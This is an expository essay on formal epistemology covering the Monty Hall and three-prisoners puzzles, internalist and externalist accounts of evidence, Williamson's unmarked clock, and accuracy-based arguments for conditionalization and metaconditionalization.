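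The fair-coin answer to Monty Hall is safe for deciding whether to switch, even if the host never tosses a coin. A contestant who adopts it expects to win two thirds of the time by switching, and over many shows she does, however the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. The answer is no longer safe if she can bet different amounts depending on which door he opens, because if he favours one door, switching wins less than two thirds of the time after he opens it.

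A safe distribution may not be very useful. Grünwald mentions a Dutch weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. The figure is about right for the Netherlands over a year, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The theory leaves open how to choose the most useful of the safe distributions.

### A prior over mechanisms

Bayesians object that this caution is unnecessary. If prisoner a is uncertain about q, he can assign credences to its possible values and then condition on the jailer's answer as usual. If his prior for q has mean m, his probability that the jailer would name b if a were to live is m. His probability of living after hearing "b" is therefore m/(1 + m).

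The prisoner's chance depends only on m, the mean of his credence over q. If he spreads his credence evenly over all values of q, m is 1/2 and his chance is 1/3. The same is true if he is sure that the jailer has a fixed favourite but has no idea whether it is b or c. If he suspects that the jailer likes to name b, and m is 0.9, his chance is 9/19, or about 0.47. As m goes from 0 to 1, his chance covers de Cooman and Zaffalon's whole range, from 0 to 1/2.

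The jailer's answer is evidence about q, since a jailer who tends to name b is more likely to have done so. Averaging q/(1 + q) over the prior ignores this evidence and gives the wrong result, which for the uniform prior is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Grünwald and Halpern warn against the same shortcut in their own setting, and observe that someone who used it would never learn from data.

Priors with the same mean can lead to different credences after repeated reports, so not knowing a friend's habits is different from knowing that he tosses a coin. Two reports of "at most 4" about the same roll lower the listener's credence in {3,4} to 1/5 if she knows that her friend tosses a coin each time. If he has a fixed but unknown probability of saying "at most 4" on a 3 or a 4, and her prior for it is uniform, the chance of two such answers on those faces is 1/3 instead of 1/4, so her credence falls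 only to 1/4. If she is sure that he always gives the same answer on those faces but does not know which, her credence stays at 1/3.

A prior with mean 1/2 gives the same answer as the worst-case method for the original remarks, but this is because those remarks are symmetric. The two methods give different credences in a 5 when the friend says either "at most 5" or "at least 5".

| | After "at most 5" | After "at least 5" |
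|---|---|---|
| Condition on the content | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Keep every mechanism | 0 to 1/5 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Guard against the worst (logarithmic loss) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Ignore the report | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Use a prior with mean 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The Bayesian can appeal to I. J. Good's theorem that, judged by her own prior, a person never does worse on average by using free information than by ignoring it. Grünwald and Halpern reply that this reassures only those who believe their priors, and that many statisticians choose a prior because it is convenient. In one of their examples, someone predicts a result from a signal that is in fact irrelevant to it, after seeing four earlier cases, and one kind of mistake carries 1.4 times the loss of the other. With a uniform prior over the possible connections between signal and result, her expected loss is about 14 per cent higher than if she had ignored the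 signal. If the signal had been a perfect guide, however, ignoring it would have led to a much larger loss than using it.

Grünwald sees no compelling reason to adopt a single distribution over the host's habits in the Monty Hall problem. This seems right for a contestant who knows nothing about him, though symmetry gives her some reason to treat the two doors alike. It is less persuasive when the friend has already reported many rolls. The listener knows that the die is fair, so her probability of hearing "at most 4" is (1 + q)/3, where q is his probability of saying it on a 3 or a 4. If he has said it on 3,600 of 6,000 rolls, q is close to 0.8, and her credence in {3,4} should be about 4/9 after "at most 4" and 1/6 after "at least 3". She can work this out without ever seeing the die, as long as his habit stays the same.

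## Must the possible evidence form a partition?

The friend's two remarks about the die overlap only if the state space leaves out what the friend says. But possible evidence may also overlap because a person's evidence does not determine what her evidence is, and in that case enlarging the state space may not remove the overlap.

Suppose that, in the space of eight pairs of faces and remarks, where the friend tosses a coin when the die shows a 3 or a 4, the listener becomes certain that the roll is at most 4 without learning what he said. She can rule out only the two pairs in which the die shows a 5 or a 6, so conditioning raises her credence in {3,4} to 1/2, as it did in the small space. The larger space contains the event that he said "at most 4", but she cannot condition on it if it is not part of her evidence.

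*Internalists* about evidence hold that a rational person's possible evidence always forms a partition, because one's evidence always settles what one's total evidence is. *Externalists* hold that it can fail to form one. *Updating for Externalists* illustrates the internalist's position with a game in which Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups and you try to sneak a look under one. You might learn only that the ball is not under cup 1, or only that it is not under cup 2, and both are true if it is under cup 3. The internalist replies that you will also notice how your credences have changed, and that because only one such change will occur, your possible evidence forms a partition after all. Most externalists would accept something like this about the cups, but they look for counterexamples in perception and memory.

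### Lewis's ideal subject

Lewis's betting argument for conditionalization assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition. The reason is that Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, a course handout from 1972, takes the possible evidence to consist of propositions that describe every alternative course of experience in full detail. Two different full descriptions of the same experience cannot both be true. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, makes the same point about maximally specific descriptions of a person's total evidence, and adds that there are only finitely many of these descriptions because our powers of discrimination are limited.

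Gallow observes that even these descriptions need a final clause, "and that is all". Suppose a deaf person and a hearing person have exactly the same experiences of sight, touch, taste and smell. A complete description of the deaf person's experiences is also true of the hearing person, who experiences sounds as well. The two people's descriptions exclude each other only if the deaf person's ends with "and that is all".

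Lewis was describing an ideally rational person who, he says, never mistakes his evidence and should give no credence to having mistaken it. Otherwise someone could profit by selling him insurance against errors he never makes. Ordinary people do make such errors, and Lewis agrees that it would be unreasonable for them to conditionalize all the way to certainty.

Gallow doubts that the ideal is relevant to anyone else. Someone who looks up at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that there are 1,157 stars in view. It would be irrational for her to become certain of that number without counting, even if she happened to be right and the number was in some sense available to her. In an example Gallow takes from Lara Buchak, a man decides not to open an envelope that contains evidence either that his wife has been faithful or that she has cheated. Perhaps he ought to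 open it, but as long as he doesn't, he has no reason to become more confident of either.

These examples show that evidence can be much less detailed than a full description of experience, but they do not show that possible pieces of evidence can overlap. Coarse propositions can also form a partition, as "Orion is visible" and "Orion is not visible" do.

### From access to a partition

Another argument for partitions applies however coarse the evidence is. Let T(E) be the proposition that E is one's total evidence. The argument's premises are that total evidence is always true, and that anyone whose total evidence is E also has T(E) as part of her evidence.

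A person's total evidence entails everything else in her evidence. If E is her total evidence, her evidence includes T(E), so E entails T(E). Since total evidence is true, T(E) also entails E, so the two propositions are true in exactly the same states. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the propositions that might be her total evidence. As before, exactly one of T(E₁), …, T(Eₙ) is true in each state. The same must hold of E₁, …, Eₙ, so they form a partition.

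If total evidence could be false, E would still entail T(E), and the possible pieces of evidence would still exclude one another. But they might not cover every state, since in some states they might all be false.

*Updating for Externalists* notes that the converse also holds. If the possible evidence is sure to form a partition, E is true only when every alternative is false, so someone who has E can infer that E is her total evidence. Internalism is therefore equivalent to the claim that possible evidence always forms a partition.

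Internalism implies several *access principles*. *Positive access* holds that if something is part of your evidence, your evidence includes the fact that it is. *Negative access* holds that if something is not part of your evidence, your evidence includes the fact that it is not. The *Brouwer principle* holds that if something is false, your evidence includes the fact that you do not have it as evidence. With Ev(A) for "A is part of one's evidence", they are:

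- Positive access: if Ev(A), then Ev(Ev(A)).
- Negative access: if not Ev(A), then Ev(not Ev(A)).
- Brouwer: if not A, then Ev(not Ev(A)).

Someone who can tell what her total evidence is can work out what it includes and what it leaves out, so she has positive and negative access. If evidence is always true, it never includes a falsehood, and the Brouwer principle then follows. A counterexample to any of these principles would therefore be a counterexample to internalism.

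The listener who is certain only that the roll is at most 4 would violate positive access. Her evidence leaves open that the die landed on 3 and her friend said "at least 3", in which case she became certain of that instead. So her evidence includes that the roll is at most 4, but not that her evidence includes this.

### The unmarked clock

The best-known case against positive access comes from Timothy Williamson, whose *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013) describes an unmarked clock face with a single hand, seen from some distance. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* discusses a version in which the hand can point in any of 60 directions. If it points at 53, a person with good but imperfect eyesight can tell only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54, and if it points at 52, only that it is somewhere from 51 to 53. Both ranges include 52 and 53.

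Gallow sets out the argument as a conflict between three claims, which for a hand at 53 are:

1. The strongest thing she learns about the hand's position is that it is somewhere from 52 to 54.
2. Her evidence includes the fact that if the hand is at 54, her evidence does not rule out every position beyond 54.
3. Positive access is true.

The first claim is that she can see something, but not everything. The second is that she knows her eyesight cannot distinguish a position from the one right next to it.

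By the first claim, her evidence includes the fact that the hand is no further than 54. By positive access, her evidence also includes the fact that it includes this. But by the second claim, she knows that her evidence would not include this if the hand were at 54. It follows from her evidence that the hand is not at 54, which contradicts the first claim. The argument assumes that evidence includes whatever follows from it. Gallow thinks positive access is the least plausible of the three.

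Williamson also shows how little she may know about her own evidence. Each interval has the same length and is centred on the hand's actual position, so the interval from 52 to 54 is her total evidence only if the hand is at exactly 53. If she could tell that this interval was her total evidence, she could read the clock perfectly. But if she started out thinking every position equally likely, the probability that it is her total evidence, given her evidence, is only 1/3. For an interval that extends h positions in each direction, the probability is 1/(2h + 1), which we can make as small as we like by dividing the dial more finely while her eyesight stays the same.

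Adding reports to the state space does not help here. The position of the hand determines her evidence, so every state in the original space already specifies it.

Real people do not know exactly how good their eyesight is. Williamson considers someone whose margin of error is as likely to be larger than she thinks as smaller. He finds that, on her evidence, she is no more likely than not to know the strongest thing she does in fact know about the hand.

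Robert Stalnaker keeps positive access and rejects the second claim. Salow develops this reply by supposing that the observer's evidence depends on her best guess about the hand's position. Suppose a guess is never off by more than one position. If she guesses 53, the hand is between 52 and 54, and it may well be at 54, so the second claim is false. She makes only one guess, and if she can always tell what it is, her possible evidence forms a partition. As with the friend's remark, to update on her guess she needs to know how likely she is to make each guess for each position of the hand.

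Salow calls this account of the clock a promissory note because other philosophers have raised objections that he does not answer. The account also requires that a person can always tell what her best guess is, which is more plausible for a number she has chosen than for the visual impression that led her to it.

### False memories and doubtful gauges

Gallow uses a case of false memory to argue against the Brouwer principle. Normally a person who acquires some evidence at noon still has it a minute later, because she remembers it. Suppose someone has tampered with her memory so that she seems to remember a false proposition, and she has no sign of the tampering. Her evidence is compatible with her memory being normal, and so with her having the remembered proposition as evidence. So although the proposition is false, her evidence does not include the fact that she lacks it as evidence. An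 internalist could deny that memory normally preserves evidence, but then it is hard to see why someone who conditionalized on a proposition yesterday should still be certain of it today.

Perception provides a similar case. Someone who looks at a red wall in good light seems to get the evidence that it is red. If she looks at a white wall under a red lamp, she cannot get that evidence, because it would be false, but she cannot tell that she lacks it. Internalists reply that in both cases her evidence is only that the wall looks red. Salow accepts this reply but admits that avoiding scepticism about the external world is then a deep puzzle.

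Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* gives another reason not to restrict evidence to how things appear. Scientists condition on instrument readings, interest rates and the locations of fossils, hardly ever on facts about their own minds. They can also mistakenly become certain of such things. Rescorla therefore prefers a version of conditionalization that does not require the evidence to be true. This version would cover more of what people do, but without the premise that evidence is true, the possible evidence is no longer guaranteed to cover every state.

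Gallow also finds overlap where what an experience shows depends on a background theory. If the theory is true, the experience shows whether some proposition is true; otherwise it shows nothing. Suppose a driver is 90 per cent confident that her fuel gauge works. She thinks the tank is as likely as not to be more than half full, whether or not the gauge works. The strongest thing she can be sure of about the tank is "if the gauge works, the tank is more than half full" after a high reading, and "if the gauge works, the tank is not more than half full" after a low one. Both are true if the gauge is broken. Conditioning on either would raise her credence that it is broken from 10 per cent to about 18, so she would trust the gauge less whatever it showed.

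The problem in this case seems to go away if we enlarge the space of possibilities to include the gauge's reading, which the driver also learns. If a broken gauge is equally likely to read high or low, conditioning on the reading leaves her credence that the gauge is broken at 10 per cent. A larger space would not help if her experience made nothing certain except the conditional. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* proposes a new updating rule for evidence of this kind.

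### Inquiries that cannot disappoint

Salow defends the access principles by showing what a person could do if the principles failed. Suppose she wants to believe that she is popular, whether or not she is, and now has credence 1/2 that she is. She asks a friend who knows the truth to set the unmarked clock to 53 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and set it to 52 or 54. If she then looks and the hand is at 53, her evidence rules out none of the three positions, and her credence stays at 1/2. If it is at 52, her evidence rules out 54 but not 53, and conditioning raises her credence that she is popular to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. The same happens if it is at 54. Looking at the clock can therefore raise her credence that she is popular but cannot lower it.

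With externalist assumptions about good and bad cases of perception, she can do better still, with an inquiry that is certain to make her more confident that she is popular. If she is popular, her friend shows her a red wall and lets her hear a real bird. If she is not, he tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the wall with a white one under a red lamp or the bird with a convincing flute. Suppose that the real things give her conclusive evidence of themselves and the fakes give her no evidence. If she is popular, she becomes certain that she is. If she is not, she can rule out only the possibility that the real item is a fake, so her credence that she is popular again rises to 2/3.

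Salow finds these results absurd and concludes that evidence must always settle what one's evidence is. But the calculations also assume that the agent should conditionalize. *Updating for Externalists* accepts that the results are absurd but attributes them to conditionalization instead. Salow replies that any alternative rule that prevents the manipulation must sometimes forbid the agent to raise her credence in the claim, even when she is certain that her total evidence now supports it more strongly. This is a real problem if support means probability conditional on the evidence, but an externalist who rejects conditionalization has reason to question that measure of support too.

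Salow's later paper *Elusive Externalism* takes a middle position, on which the access principles are false but a rational person can never suspect that she is herself a counterexample to them. Her learning scenario would then always form a partition, since it contains only what she thinks she might learn. Gallow uses the same definition to support the opposite conclusion, that a learning scenario need not form a partition. Even if possible evidence could never really overlap, someone might reasonably be unsure of this and plan for overlap. Gallow's suggestion seems more natural, because it is hard to see why a person who accepts the argument about the clock could not apply it to herself.

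### Three people and one object

In Gallow's main argument, a psychologist has put an object in a room. The object is green or blue, and a cube or a sphere, but it is not a blue cube. Either the room is lit and visitors can see the object's colour but not its shape, or it is dark and they can feel its shape. Every visitor learns the same thing. A truthful friend who has already been in tells the next visitor one of three things: that she will learn "green" or "blue", that she will learn "cube" or "sphere", or that she will learn "green" or "sphere". We can call the visitors who hear these remarks Colour, Shape and Mixed.

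The object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and these correspond to the atoms {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} of the die. "Green" corresponds to "at most 4" and "sphere" to "at least 3". Suppose each visitor gives each of the three objects a credence of 1/3 after hearing the friend.

Gallow shows that two attractive principles conflict:

- The rational new credence in a proposition on learning E depends only on one's prior credences in E and in the proposition together with E.
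- Updating rationally never exposes a person to a planned sure loss.

Colour's possible evidence forms a partition, so she must conditionalize to be safe from a sure loss. She must therefore raise her credence in a green sphere to 1/2 if she learns "green". Mixed has the same prior credences, so by the first principle she must do the same. Shape's possible evidence also forms a partition, so by the same reasoning both Shape and Mixed must raise their credence in a green sphere to 1/2 if they learn "sphere". Mixed will therefore raise her credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever she learns, which exposes her to the sure loss described earlier.

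The argument works as long as three people could have started with different credences and ended up with the same ones after hearing their different remarks, even if the friend's remark changes some people's credences.

An internalist will say that Mixed also learns whether the room was lit, so her possible evidence forms a partition and differs from that of the other two. Gallow replies that the friend's remarks overlap as well, since all the remarks that mention "green" are true if she is going to learn "green". Her possible evidence therefore overlaps again if those remarks belong to a learning scenario, and if they do not, she has acquired evidence that the betting argument does not cover. The internalist can answer that she learned that her friend made that remark, not just that it was true. This is a fair answer, but it requires her to have credences about what he might have said, and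 the same requirement applies to each new source of evidence.

There are three ways out of the conflict. Hild, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield restrict conditionalization to possible evidence that forms a partition. David Christensen and Timothy Williamson deny that exposure to a planned loss over time shows that someone's beliefs are irrational. Internalists deny that three people could be in the situations Gallow describes.

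### What else one might have learned

This choice reflects a disagreement about what determines the rational response to evidence. On a *contrastive* view, the response can depend on what other evidence one might have received, while on a *noncontrastive* view, it depends only on one's prior credences and the evidence one did receive. Mixed and Colour can start with the same prior credences and both learn exactly "green", and only a contrastive view allows them to respond differently.

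A noncontrastive view, like the contrastive one, can explain why the listener in the die example should respond differently to "at most 4" if her friend is answering a yes-or-no question than if he tosses a coin to choose his remark. Her total evidence includes how he came to speak, so she learns different things in the two cases. The remarks he might have made affect only her prior credence that he would make this one. The two views disagree only about people who have the same priors and the same total evidence but different possible alternatives. If internalists are right about evidence, there can be no such people, and the contrastive view adds nothing to the noncontrastive one.

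If the possible evidence can fail to form a partition, neither side can keep every argument for conditionalization. The argument that evidence cannot favour any of the states in which it is true does not depend on what else one might have learned. It would therefore apply to Mixed as much as to Colour, so someone who holds a contrastive view must reject it. Someone who holds a noncontrastive view can accept it, but must then say that Mixed is rational despite being open to a planned loss. Anyone who does so can no longer use the betting argument, even when the possible evidence does form a partition, because its premise is that no rational person is open to such a loss.

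## Which rule for someone unsure what her evidence is?

The betting argument for conditionalization assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition, so it does not help a person who may be unable to tell what her evidence is. Several philosophers have looked to accuracy for guidance instead. They use a *strictly proper* score, by which anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. The Brier score has this property. Someone who thinks a proposition has probability p, and considers holding credence x in it, expects the score

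p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest, and therefore best, when x = p.

An *update plan* assigns a set of credences to each proposition that might be one's total evidence, and one follows it by adopting those credences whenever that proposition is one's total evidence. Being certain of every truth is not an update plan, because different propositions may be true in two states where a person learns the same thing. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that if the possible evidence forms a partition, the plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy of all update plans on any strictly proper score.

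Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the result also requires the person to be certain that whatever she learns is true. Together, the two assumptions mean that for each proposition she might learn, she is certain that she will learn it if and only if it is true. Suppose she is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It might also rain there while she hears only static, in which case the proposition would be true but she wouldn't learn it. Saying that she learns only how the report sounds to her doesn't solve the problem, because she could hear the reporter stress the word "raining" without noticing the stress.

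### Conditioning on having learned it

Schoenfield proves a more general result that needs neither assumption. As before, T(E) is the proposition that E is one's total evidence. The expected accuracy of a plan is the sum, over every E that one might learn and every state s in T(E), of

P(s) × the accuracy in s of the credences planned for E.

The events T(E) form a partition even when the propositions E overlap, so this sum counts each state once. For a single E, the terms add up to P(T(E)) times the expected accuracy of the planned credences under P(· | T(E)). Since the score is strictly proper, this expected accuracy is highest when the planned credences are P(· | T(E)) themselves. The choice for one E does not affect the terms for any other, so the best overall plan is to adopt P(· | T(E)) for every E.

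So someone who learns E should condition on T(E), the proposition that her total evidence is E. Hild, who reached the same rule by considering bets, calls it *auto-epistemic conditionalization*, and others call it *metaconditionalization*. If the possible evidence propositions form a partition, E and T(E) are true in the same states, so the rule is ordinary conditionalization. For a listener whose friend describes a die, the rule amounts to conditioning on the fact that the friend gave that description.

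Zendejas Medina reports that Hild also proved that this is the only plan safe from a planned loss. This is compatible with there being many safe strategies for the die, because those strategies covered only bets on the die. If a bookmaker also takes bets on what the friend will say, only one of those strategies is safe, and the listener's credences about the friend's remarks determine which.

A small model shows how far the two rules can diverge. A dial has three positions in a row, all equally likely, and a person looking at it cannot distinguish the hand's position from the ones next to it. It is a shorter version of the unmarked clock. Her total evidence depends on where the hand is:

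| Hand at | Total evidence | Credences in 1, 2, 3 after conditioning on the evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | {1,2,3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 3 | {2,3} | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.500 |

Conditionalization gives position 2 a credence of 1/2 when the hand is elsewhere and only 1/3 when it is there. Her expected credence in position 2 is 4/9, although her prior is 1/3, so the rule violates Reflection. Her expected Brier score is 0.556.

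Metaconditionalization gets a perfect score of 0. The person's total evidence is {1,2} only when the hand is at 1, so conditioning on the fact that this is her total evidence makes her certain that the hand is there. The same happens at the other positions, so anyone who followed the rule would always identify the hand's position correctly, despite being unable to distinguish neighbouring positions.

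### The externalist's dilemma

Metaconditionalization rules out rational uncertainty about what one's evidence is, because conditioning on T(E) makes a person certain of T(E). An externalist therefore seems forced to give up either conditionalization or the idea that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy. Replacing conditionalization with metaconditionalization, the more accurate rule, would mean giving up externalism as well.

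She faces the same problem if she chooses a different account of what determines the rational response, because Schoenfield's proof uses no special feature of learning. If rational credences depend on which experience a person has, or on any other fact that divides the possibilities into a partition, the most accurate plan will make a rational person certain of that fact whenever it obtains. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who accepts the accuracy principle must accept that there is a class of propositions of which rational people are certain if and only if they are true. Schoenfield thinks the most promising course for those who deny that such a class exists is to reject the accuracy principle.

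The dilemma also arises for Bayesians who, instead of updating in steps, condition an initial prior on all the evidence a person has at the time. The initial prior represents her credences before she had any evidence. Zendejas Medina notes that Das (2019) proved a result similar to Schoenfield's for this kind of updating.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, raises another doubt, about how plans are evaluated. She argues that if we judge a plan by its results when someone carries it out, we have to assume everything that carrying it out involves. Assuming that the person learns E takes us from conditionalization to metaconditionalization. But she also comes to have the planned credences, so we should assume that too. Suppose you learn that a friend is buying a salamander, which will be either red or spotted. She likes you to be right, so she will buy the kind you believe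 she is buying, and toss a coin if you have no opinion. Planning to be certain that it is red guarantees that you will be perfectly accurate, even though the rational response seems to be a credence of 1/2 in each kind, which would make you less accurate. Horowitz concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition to have.

The salamander example is a good reason not to equate rational credences with those of the most accurate plan, but it does not undermine Schoenfield's proof. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the states stay the same whatever credences one plans to adopt. The salamander example violates this assumption, but the dial example satisfies it because the observer's plan does not affect where the hand points.

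### Plans for what one has learned

Zendejas Medina accepts that metaconditionalization is the best plan of its kind but denies that one must always carry it out. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. She has the best hand, but she cannot see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that one of them has a better hand. She is not required to raise, because she has not learned that she has the best hand. Similarly, metaconditionalization is a plan for what to believe if one's total evidence is E, and someone who has learned E without learning T(E) has not learned that this condition holds.

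But she has learned E, so she should carry out her best plan for the case where E is true. Zendejas Medina shows, from some assumptions about rational preference, that she should compare such plans by their expected value conditional on E. If the value is accuracy, and the accuracy measure is strictly proper, then P(· | E) is the best choice, so she should conditionalize. This argument doesn't require the possible evidence to form a partition.

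The argument also has a practical version, which does not assume that credences aim at accuracy. Suppose a person's credence in A after learning E would differ from P(A | E). She would then be indifferent between accepting a bet on A at a price equal to her new credence and declining it. But beforehand she had a definite preference about whether to accept this bet if E was true, and all she has learned since is that E is true. Zendejas Medina compares her to someone who says a raincoat is better than an umbrella if it rains, and then takes the umbrella because she has learned that it is raining.

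The dial example shows a weakness in this defence. The best plan for {1,2} gives each position a credence of 1/2, because the hand is equally likely to be at either when {1,2} is true. But the person carries out this plan only at position 1, since her total evidence at position 2 is weaker. Each plan is best over all the states in which its condition holds, but she uses it in only some of them, which was also the problem with the bookmaker's argument for conditionalization.

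Zendejas Medina replies that an updating rule should reflect what the evidence supports, and that E may support different things from the fact that one has E as evidence. For example, the proposition that it is raining does little to support the claim that one has evidence about the weather, but having that proposition as evidence entails the claim. This view of support is reasonable, but someone about to look at the dial still expects conditionalization to make her less accurate about position 2 than keeping her prior would. Her expected Brier score on that question is 0.315 if she conditionalizes and 0.222 if she ignores what she sees.

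Some arguments for conditionalization do not use plans. Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, starts from the idea that once a person has learned E, she should not care how accurate her credences would be in states where E is false. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew had already shown that P(· | E) maximizes the sum of prior probability times accuracy over the states in E alone. Rooyakkers aims to reach the same conclusion without expected values. One reason to avoid them is Pettigrew's objection that a person who has learned E knows her prior is defective, because it gives E less than full credence, so it is odd for her to choose new credences by their expected accuracy under that prior.

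Leitgeb and Pettigrew's calculation works whether or not the possible pieces of evidence overlap, because it doesn't depend on what else the person might have learned. It therefore doesn't reflect that she would have had different evidence in some of the states in E. This is acceptable on a noncontrastive view of evidence, but on a contrastive view the calculation omits something relevant.

### Rules that one can only try to follow

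Metaconditionalization may seem unfair to someone who learns E but cannot tell that she has learned it. As Schoenfield reports, Bronfman (2014) rejected a similar rule for this reason. Bronfman proposed that a person should choose the most accurate update procedure she can competently carry out, and she may not be able to carry out metaconditionalization competently.

Schoenfield raises two difficulties for the proposal. The first is that a person can be wrong about her own abilities. Suppose a mother reasonably believes that whatever she sees, she will be certain that her child is the best player on the team. If the rational procedure is the best of those she thinks she can carry out, she ought to be certain that her child is the best even if she later turns out to be able to see that the child is mediocre. Second, Schoenfield argues that metaconditionalization is no harder than conditionalization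 for an ideal processor of information. Both rules operate on the proposition learned, and metaconditionalization adds the step of putting "I learned that" in front of it.

The second reply assumes that the processor receives the right proposition. A mechanism could respond to E by producing the credences P(· | T(E)) without first checking that E was the input, so someone can conform to a rule without being able to identify its input. But she cannot be sure of conforming if she sometimes responds to the wrong input.

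*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) uses the unmarked clock to show that this is a problem for ordinary conditionalization too. Suppose the observer of our short dial may mistake any position for the one next to it. If a rule prescribes different credences for positions 1 and 2, she may adopt the wrong ones. A rule that she is certain to follow must therefore prescribe the same credences for 1 and 2, and likewise for 2 and 3, so she would learn nothing by looking. Isaacs and Russell conclude that we should compare the results of trying to follow each rule, including the results of our mistakes, rather than consider only rules that we are certain to follow.

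Suppose the observer forms an impression of where the hand is and applies her rule as if the impression were correct. When she is wrong, her impression is off by one position, and if the hand is at position 2, she is equally likely to err in either direction. These are her expected Brier scores over the three positions.

| What she tries to do | Impression always right | Right 80% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
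|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on her evidence | 0.556 | 0.567 | 0.583 |
| Condition on having that evidence | 0 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Allow for errors in her impression | 0 | 0.319 | 0.556 |
| Keep her prior | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An externalist can use this distinction to resist the dilemma. Schoenfield's theorem concerns the accuracy of following a rule, so it does not show that a fallible person should try to follow metaconditionalization. If her impression is right only half the time, trying to follow that rule makes her less accurate than not looking at all.

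The reply fails for people who are reliable enough. In this example, trying to metaconditionalize is better than trying to conditionalize if the impression is right more than five times in seven. Such a threshold must exist because metaconditionalization is strictly better when she makes no errors, and the expected scores change gradually with her reliability. To defend conditionalization on grounds of accuracy, an externalist would have to explain why it is the right rule for less reliable people but not for more reliable ones.

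### Allowing for one's own mistakes

The third row of the table, where the observer treats her impression as the reading of an imperfect instrument, gives the best scores. An observer who is right 80 per cent of the time should give position 1 a credence of 8/9 and position 2 a credence of 1/9 if her impression is that the hand is at 1. If her impression is that the hand is at 2, she should give 2/3 to position 2 and 1/6 to each of the others.

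Gallow develops a rule of this kind in *Updating for Externalists*. Imagine a person in a room with a screen and four numbered buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button gives her a particular set of credences. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses the wrong button without noticing. The screen stands for what experience teaches her, and the buttons for her ways of responding. She cannot choose to respond correctly every time, but she can choose in advance which credences each button will produce.

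Let U(e) be the proposition that she responds as if experience had taught her e, and now let T(f) be the proposition that experience has in fact taught her f and nothing stronger. Gallow's rule is that when she responds in this way, her new credence in A should be the sum, over every f that experience might teach, of

P(A | T(f)) × P(T(f) | U(e)).

Gallow proves that this rule has the best expected accuracy of all the rules available to the agent, for any strictly proper score that meets two technical conditions. The rule also satisfies Reflection. If we average the new credences in A, weighting each by the probability of the response that produces it, the weights on each T(f) add up to P(T(f)), and the result is the prior credence in A. The agent therefore cannot set up an inquiry that she expects to make her more confident of something she would like to believe. If she is certain to respond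 correctly, P(T(e) | U(e)) is 1, and the rule becomes metaconditionalization.

Zendejas Medina considers this last feature a disadvantage because it means that a person can be uncertain of her evidence only if she doubts her ability to carry out her plans, whereas many externalists think that the evidence itself may not settle what her evidence is.

Oddly, the rule can also leave her unsure how she has responded. In one of Gallow's examples, a clock has four positions and the person responds correctly 80 per cent of the time. When she responds as if the hand were at 2, the rule gives her only 66 per cent credence that she responded that way. Yet she could set each button to make her certain that she has pressed it, and this certainty would always be correct. Gallow excludes that option because a person chooses how to respond to what the screen shows, not to which button her hand hits. This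 reason seems to fit the parable poorly, since she chooses beforehand what each button does. Her credences about the clock hand are the same either way.

Gallow assumes that when someone is mistaken about her evidence, she always ends up with credences she had planned for some other case. He offers no advice to someone who might end up with credences she had not planned at all.

In Isaacs and Russell's account of fallible planning, a person who tries to follow a rule guesses which state of the world she is in and adopts the credences the rule assigns to the state she guessed. If the actual state determines her guess, the best plan is to condition on the set of states in which she would make the same guess. These sets form a partition, even if what we would ordinarily call her evidence does not.

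If chance also affects her guess, the best plan depends on the pattern of her errors. Isaacs and Russell first consider a clock with twelve positions, where she is equally likely to guess the correct position or either neighbour. The best plan is then to condition on the three-position interval that externalists take to be her evidence. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, finds this surprising, because elsewhere conditionalization is not the best plan for fallible people. The explanation seems to be that, whatever she guesses, the hand is equally likely to be at each of the three positions, so allowing for her mistakes gives the same credences as conditioning on the interval. If her guesses were right 80 per cent of the time, the two methods would give different credences.

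In their next example, someone in a café is expecting an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognizes her friend, but she mistakes the stranger for her friend half the time. Externalists might say that she has conclusive evidence when the friend comes in and no relevant evidence when the stranger does. Conditionalization would then require her credence that the person is her friend to be 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. But if she tries to follow this rule, she will be certain that the person is her friend half the time when a stranger comes in.

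Isaacs and Russell find that she should instead plan to have a credence of 2/3 that it is her friend if it is her friend, and 0 if it is a stranger. She will guess "friend" whenever it is her friend and half the time when it is a stranger, so two thirds of her "friend" guesses are correct. She guesses "stranger" only when it is a stranger. Her expected Brier score for the proposition that it is her friend is 0.167 on this plan. Trying to conditionalize would give 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by not looking and keeping her prior.

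Schwarz agrees that conditionalization fails here but doubts that guesses are a good way to model updating. People who conditionalize do not ordinarily guess which state is actual, and it is unclear why every plan open to someone should involve the same guess. Schwarz also distinguishes having imperfect senses, which is no sign of irrationality, from being unable to hold the right credence. The evidence might support a proposition to degree 0.8 when a person can only have a credence of 0, 1/2 or 1. We can ask which of these three is best for her, but the credence she ought to have is still 0.8.

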